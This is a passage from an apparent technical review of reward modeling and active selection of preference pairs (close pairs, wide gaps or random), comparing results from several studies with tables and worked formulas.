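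This model was about as accurate as Bradley–Terry at predicting individual choices (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and better at finding divided pairs. It ranked a strongly divided pair above an agreed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for Bradley–Terry. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 was better than this one at finding divided pairs (64.8% against 58.2%), though less accurate at predicting choices. Unlike a bell curve, the whole distribution can represent two camps with nobody in between.

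Predicted disagreement can also expose problems with evaluation. Zhang and colleagues used the rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark graded by a language model. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the grader always preferred compliance. A developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would lose points on these prompts.

Variance is hard to learn from comparisons. Within one prompt, multiplying all the reward differences and all the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A clear difference with noisy judges therefore looks the same as a slight difference with careful ones. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with two additional yes-or-no labels per response, which state whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and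 a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores for the probabilities of passing each threshold, the standard deviation and mean are

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that passes them with probabilities of 84% and 16% has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31% instead, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

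The table compares models trained on two of the four datasets in the experiment. "Variance" is the bell-curve model without the additional labels, and "anchored" is the same model with them. A DeepSeek language model provided these labels. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

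| Training data | Model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref | Variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Anchored | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
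| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3 | Variance | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anchored | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

The anchored models scored four to nine points higher than soft-label Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. Their advantage was much smaller on human preferences, and on MultiPref they scored lower than soft-label Bradley–Terry. For both datasets, soft labels gave better probabilities on PPE-P than majority labels did, and they require no extra annotation if the individual votes already exist.

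The anchored model's gains probably do not come from a better account of human disagreement. The additional labels came from a language model or an existing reward model, not from a range of people, so they mainly reflect one strong grader's view of quality. None of the comparison models received these labels, so training a Bradley–Terry model with them would show how much the variance itself contributes.

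Fang and colleagues also used the variance to choose among several responses to a prompt, ranking them by a low quantile of the predicted reward instead of the mean. For example, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −0.6 at the 10% quantile, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.9, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean. Lower quantiles led to better choices in their test. If the variance does reflect divided opinion, this rule favours responses that hardly anyone dislikes over responses that many people love and some hate, which is a decision about whose preferences count. The test doesn't show whether people would endorse that decision, because its scores came from another reward model.

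## Choosing which preference pairs to label: close pairs, wide gaps or random

Annotators disagree most about pairs of similar quality, and uncertainty sampling selects pairs that the reward model scores similarly. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, so a team has to leave most pairs unlabelled. Different researchers have recommended labelling the closest pairs, the most unequal pairs or random pairs, and experiments support each recommendation. These experiments differ in what they measured and in who or what supplied the labels.

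### How much a label on a close pair is worth

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the rewards of two responses, and $p$ the probability that an annotator prefers the better one. A label says more about $\Delta$ where $p$ changes quickly with $\Delta$, and less where labels are noisy. Fisher information combines the two by dividing the squared slope of $p$ by the variance of the label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope and the variance both equal $p(1-p)$, so

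$$I(\Delta) = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

| Reward difference | Chance of preferring the better response | Information about the difference | Information about the cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |

According to the third column, one label on a tie is worth about 2.4 labels on a pair where people prefer the better response 88% of the time. This figure already accounts for annotators choosing at random between equal responses, so ordinary disagreement on close pairs is not a reason to avoid labelling them. The advantage would disappear if close pairs took annotators more than 2.4 times as long to label as the wider ones.

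The last column is for a reward model that is learning how much each factual error lowers the reward, where the true value is 1. If the responses differ by $x$ errors, the information is $x^2 p(1-p)$. A pair with equally many errors in both responses provides no information, and a pair is most informative when about 92% of people prefer the better response. So close pairs are more informative than wide-gap pairs only when the responses in both kinds of pair differ by the same amount in the features that the model uses. The valuable close pairs contain quite different responses whose merits balance, such as an accurate but dull answer and a lively one with a mistake.

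Careless annotators add noise that the Bradley–Terry model leaves out. If they choose at random 20% of the time on every pair, the information in a tie falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and in an 88% pair from 0.105 to 0.045. Uniform carelessness hurts the clear pair more because a random answer is most misleading where the model predicts near-certainty. Close pairs lose their advantage when carelessness concentrates on them, for instance because annotators give up on hard comparisons. If annotators never guess on the 88% pair, that pair becomes more informative once they guess on more than about 35% of ties.

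Labels are even less informative when labelers hold different values. If half of them favor one response by a reward difference of 3 and half favor the other by the same amount, votes split evenly, as in a tie, but a small shift in the average preference would change very few votes. Each label then carries only about 0.008 units of information about that average, a thirtieth of what it carries at an ordinary tie.

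### Close pairs whose winner is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the current version of the argument for close pairs. Their learner has to find out which response wins in every pair in the pool. It keeps a confidence interval for each reward difference, and once the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the winner is settled and the pair needs no more labels. The greedy version of their method selects the pair with the largest value of

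$$\text{uncertainty} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

where the uncertainty is half the width of the interval. Three invented pairs show how this differs from simpler rules:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Uncertainty | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on uncertainty picks A, even though A's winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling picks C, which has the smallest estimated difference but also a narrow interval. Zhao and Jun's rule picks B.

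In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based only on uncertainty. Suppose that 100 pairs have nothing in common, 99 have a reward difference of 1, and one has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200 labels. The uncertainty rule needs about 10,000, because it keeps labelling all 100 pairs until the hardest is settled.

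Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training a simple reward model on top of a fixed language model and adding 50 labels at a time. On average over 50 runs, their rule consistently produced a more accurate reward model than random selection and four other rules did. Uncertainty sampling was less accurate at first but eventually came close. In a synthetic test, uncertainty sampling did worst. The two items in each of the 40 closest pairs differed in nearly the same way, so labelling those pairs gave the model little information about the other 60.

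Crowdworkers labeled Anthropic's data, so this test does include human error. But the dataset leaves out the weakest preferences, where errors should be most common. The workers also finished labeling long before anyone selected the pairs, so the test can't show the effect of a session full of close comparisons.

A selection rule that aims to get every pair right can use much of the labeling budget on pairs where the choice hardly matters. At a reward difference of 0.05, for example, about 51% of people prefer the better response. Identifying that response from the pair's labels alone would take roughly 6,000 labels, yet hardly anyone would be disappointed if a chatbot gave the other one.

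### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn a user's preferences by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. In their example, the robot's only information is that the user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. It asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but nobody could see the difference between the two speeds.

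If people prefer whichever speed is nearer their ideal, asking them to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second would split the range at 5, just as asking about 4.9 and 5.1 does. The robot's prediction would be equally uncertain for both pairs. But anyone could choose between 2 and 8, and the answer would reduce the model's uncertainty about their ideal speed, while the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 is ambiguous even to the user.

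The popular method that Bıyık and colleagues criticise can't distinguish pairs the model is unsure about from pairs the person will find hard to answer. It gives the maximum score to a question whose two options are identical. They replaced it with information gain, the same score as BALD, which gives such a question zero. In simulations, information gain led to faster learning than the older method, and users of a real robot reported that its questions were easier to answer. This comparison between two active methods doesn't show how either would have done against random questions.

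They also give a rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. It stops when no remaining question is expected to yield enough information to justify the burden of asking it, such as the user's time. To apply the rule, someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that difficult examples harm training, but they define difficulty differently from the work that supports choosing easy pairs. They trained models with DPO on half of a labelled dataset, then measured the loss on each pair in the other half. A tie has a loss of 0.69. If the model favours the chosen response by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it favours the rejected one by 2, the loss is 2.13. The most difficult pairs are therefore those whose labels most strongly contradict the model's preferences.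 Because this measure requires a label, it can be used to clean a dataset but not to choose which pairs to label next.

Gao and colleagues got better chatbots from all four starting models by training on only the easier half of one dataset and the easier 60% of another. The best share to keep rose with model size, from 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the difficult pairs exceed a small model's capacity.

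Wrong labels could still explain part of the harm. The researchers tested for them by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, and performance did not recover. But if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. The test rules out only the possibility that most of the labels were wrong.

### A rule that prefers wide gaps

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed prioritizing pairs whose two responses differ most in predicted reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so they used its implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised a response's probability.

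Their reason is that the model can learn a lot from a confident mistake. DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(r_r - r_c)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The multiplier is 0.95 if the rejected response's reward is 3 higher, 0.5 if the rewards are equal, and 0.05 if the chosen response's reward is 3 higher.

But nobody knows before labelling which wide gaps are mistakes. If the model is wrong about a share $q$ of pairs with a gap of 3, the average multiplier is $0.95q + 0.05(1-q)$. That exceeds 0.5, the multiplier for a tie, only when the model is wrong about more than half of these pairs. The multiplier is therefore a weak reason to prefer wide gaps. A stronger reason may be that responses with very different implicit rewards tend to be very different texts, which also makes the update larger.

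The table shows how often GPT-4, which also supplied the training labels, preferred the trained model's text. GPT-4 compared that text with the untrained model's output in the film review task and with a human-written summary in the summarization task.

| Task and number of labels | Random | High entropy | Wide gap | High entropy, then wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
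| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting wide-gap pairs beat random selection on both tasks. As labels accumulated, its lead shrank from 6 points to 2 on film reviews and grew from 1 point to 4 on summaries. The models were small, with about 800 million parameters.

Later papers describe Muldrew and colleagues' method in opposite ways. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of both uncertainty-based and margin-based selection. The confusion probably comes from the entropy step, which measures how unsure the model is about what to write and so selects prompts with many possible answers. It doesn't measure which answer people would prefer. When choosing pairs, the method selects the comparisons that the model is most certain about, which is the reverse of uncertainty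 sampling.

Xu and colleagues also tested the four rules from the table on reasoning tasks. After four rounds on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 34.6% with random selection, 37.3% with wide gaps and 39.4% with the combined rule. After the first round on competition problems, all four rules had accuracies between 11.0% and 11.4%, with random selection slightly ahead.

### When the smallest gaps won

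In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) also ranked pairs by the difference in implicit reward but found the reverse. Training on the pairs with the smallest differences produced the best chatbot, random pairs came second, and pairs with the largest differences came last. The order was the same whether they chose a pair from eight responses to one prompt or chose prompts from the whole collection.

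Their model had already trained on 10,000 examples that included preferences, so it had probably learned the obvious distinctions. Muldrew and colleagues' model started with no preference training. A model may benefit from pairs with wide gaps at first and close pairs later, but neither experiment tested switching from one to the other.

The implicit reward was also a poor guide to quality, and a wide gap in it often did not mean a wide gap in quality. The model's ranking matched the labels on only 61% to 63% of pairs in the sets that Yang and colleagues selected for large differences, and on 54% to 55% in the sets they selected for small differences.

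The labels came from a reward model called PairRM. A fixed reward model always labels a given pair the same way, however close the two responses are, so the labels on near-ties had none of the random variation that human labels would have. This removes the main disadvantage of choosing near-ties.

### Answers from 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of wide gaps so far. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response. A group of small reward models estimates the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picks two responses. A large language model then scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions, and the response with the higher average is labelled as preferred. The reward models retrain on the new labels before the next batch.

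The researchers used each finished dataset twice, once to train a new reward model and once to train a chatbot with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot's score is the average of four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as meaningful.

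| Rule | Pair selected | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | two random responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | best of four random responses, and one of the others | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | the pair whose outcome is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | two responses that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | a likely best response and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
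| MaxMin | best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | responses from one large and one small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | a likely best and a likely worst response | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | the pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The four rules in the bottom rows favour wide gaps, and they produced much better chatbots than the other rules. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that the researchers designed, also did well on the reward model. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with these two rules produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs. A large part of the chatbot gains comes from the general-preference benchmark, but without it DRTS would still average +0.083, compared with +0.036 for random selection.

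Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two answers of very different quality gives a cleaner signal than comparing two strong ones. DTS and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best answer, so they tend to compare good answers with each other. DRTS and DeltaUCB instead pair a good answer with a much weaker one.

Cleaner labels can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot in the table and needs no labels. It always counts the larger model's response as the better one. DPO makes the chosen text more probable and the rejected text less probable, so the chatbot also learns from what the responses contain. Pairing a strong answer with a weak one gives it a good example to imitate and a clear fault to avoid, whether or not anyone doubted which answer was better.

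None of the rules simply picks the closest pair. InfoMax comes nearest, but it picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, so it does not pick a pair that the reward models confidently predict to be a tie. The poor results for InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB are therefore only indirect evidence against labelling close pairs.

### Random selection as the rival

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that active selection gives little or no benefit over random choice, and that each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model takes about 20 times as long. The experiments used four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on new responses generated by the current model. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and the labels came from reward models and GPT-5 models.

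The paper's title covers more than its experiment tested. Oh and colleagues call their method uncertainty-based, but the method they define is Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which first picks prompts with high entropy and then the pairs with the largest differences in implicit reward. The experiment therefore compares wide gaps with random pairs and doesn't test close pairs. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method.

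Their result conflicts less with ActiveUltraFeedback than it first appears to. ActiveUltraFeedback took its responses from 30 models of very different ability, so a selection rule could find large differences in quality. Here, all the responses came from the model being trained, so there were smaller differences to find.

The extra computing time matters less when people supply the labels. Suppose a random cycle takes one minute of computing, an active cycle takes 20, and annotators need a day to label each batch. The extra 19 minutes would add little to the total, and even a small saving in labels could offset them.

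Active selection clearly helped in one setting. When Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models, was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The drops are averages over runs that varied widely, since only some of the random runs collapsed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

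### Tests with human labels

Most of these experiments used model judges, which can be very consistent. When Muldrew and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 50 pairs twice, it repeated its choice more than 90% of the time. In the early preference datasets, by contrast, two people often agreed on less than three quarters of pairs. Model judges also make errors, but not from fatigue, and their errors may not fall on the same pairs as people's. These experiments can therefore show which pairs would be useful if the labels were reliable, but not how much human error would reduce that usefulness.

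Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested both kinds of label. They trained reward models on 60 selected comparisons per run, each between two short recordings of a simulated robot or other control task. They combined five ways of estimating the model's uncertainty with selection by information gain.

With simulated labels, about 5% to 15% of which were wrong, active selection significantly beat random selection for three of the five methods. It had a small, non-significant lead for the fourth and none for the fifth. The researchers also tried selecting by entropy, which picks the pairs whose outcome is closest to 50/50. This did not beat random selection for either of the two best methods.

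With labels from crowdworkers, no active version beat its random counterpart, even with information gain. None of the reward models predicted the crowd's choices well either. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. If so, the model would stay uncertain about some comparisons however many labels it received. Careless labeling could have had a similar effect. This test was also less likely to detect a small advantage, because it had 5 runs per task instead of 12.

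The table sets out who labelled the pairs and how each study measured the gap.

| Study | Gap measured by | Labels from | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | the chatbot's implicit reward | GPT-4 | wide gaps |
| Yang and colleagues | the chatbot's implicit reward, after earlier preference training | a reward model | close pairs |
| Melikidze and colleagues | a group of reward models | a language model | wide gaps |
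| Oh and colleagues | the chatbot's implicit reward | reward models and GPT-5 | no consistent difference between wide gaps and random |
| Zhao and Jun | a reward model | crowdworkers | close pairs whose winner is in doubt |
| Zhou and Biyik | several reward models | crowdworkers | no active rule beat random |

The two tests with human labels disagree, and they differ in too many ways to show why. In one, people compared texts, and in the other, recordings of movement. Zhao and Jun also had a far larger budget and used data that excluded the weakest preferences. Neither test changed the labels' reliability while keeping everything else the same, for instance by replacing each single label with the majority vote of several.

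Active selection has had mixed results in preference learning. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) selected the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most, which made performance worse in some tasks. The paper calls this rule a crude approximation and suggests estimating the value of each comparison's information instead. Later results in simulated control tasks are mildly positive. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that selecting by disagreement between models beat random selection in one task, with the clearest advantage after 50 initial labels. With 25, the models were probably too poor for their disagreement to be a useful measure of uncertainty, and 100 were enough to train a good reward model without active selection. In *LEMUR* (2026), entropy-based selection gave a modest gain, but the amount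 of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered more.

### An accurate reward model or a better chatbot

A selection rule can help a reward model more than it helps a chatbot trained on the same labels. In ActiveUltraFeedback, InfoMax produced a reward model about as good as random selection did, but it improved the chatbot only a third as much. InfoMax ignores quality, so it may pair two poor answers. A reward model can still learn from such a pair, but DPO teaches the chatbot to write the less bad answer.

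DeltaQwen had the opposite problem, producing the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the reward model's poor result on a lack of variety, because every pair came from the same two models. A reward model could score well on those pairs by recognising the larger model's style, which would not help it judge text from other sources.

Greater accuracy may also make little difference in practice. Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots with the reward models from their active methods. The robots' final performance was similar, and either equal to or slightly below the performance of robots trained with the true rewards. Zhao and Jun tested a more direct use, choosing the best of eight responses from one chatbot with each reward model. Two larger reward models rated the responses chosen with Zhao and Jun's method above those chosen with all five alternatives,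 but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Scores from the judge that evaluates the final chatbot can also be misleading. Some of Oh and colleagues' models won more than 90% of comparisons scored by a weak judge but lost over 10 points on general benchmarks. These runs would have looked successful if the researchers had reported only the win rate.

The best pairs for training a reward model also depend on the responses it will score. As Meta's chat models improved, a growing share of their response pairs were near-ties. A reward model trained only on wide gaps would have to rank such pairs with no similar examples in its training data, so a team that selects wide gaps should test its reward model on pairs from the current chatbot, with several human labels for each.
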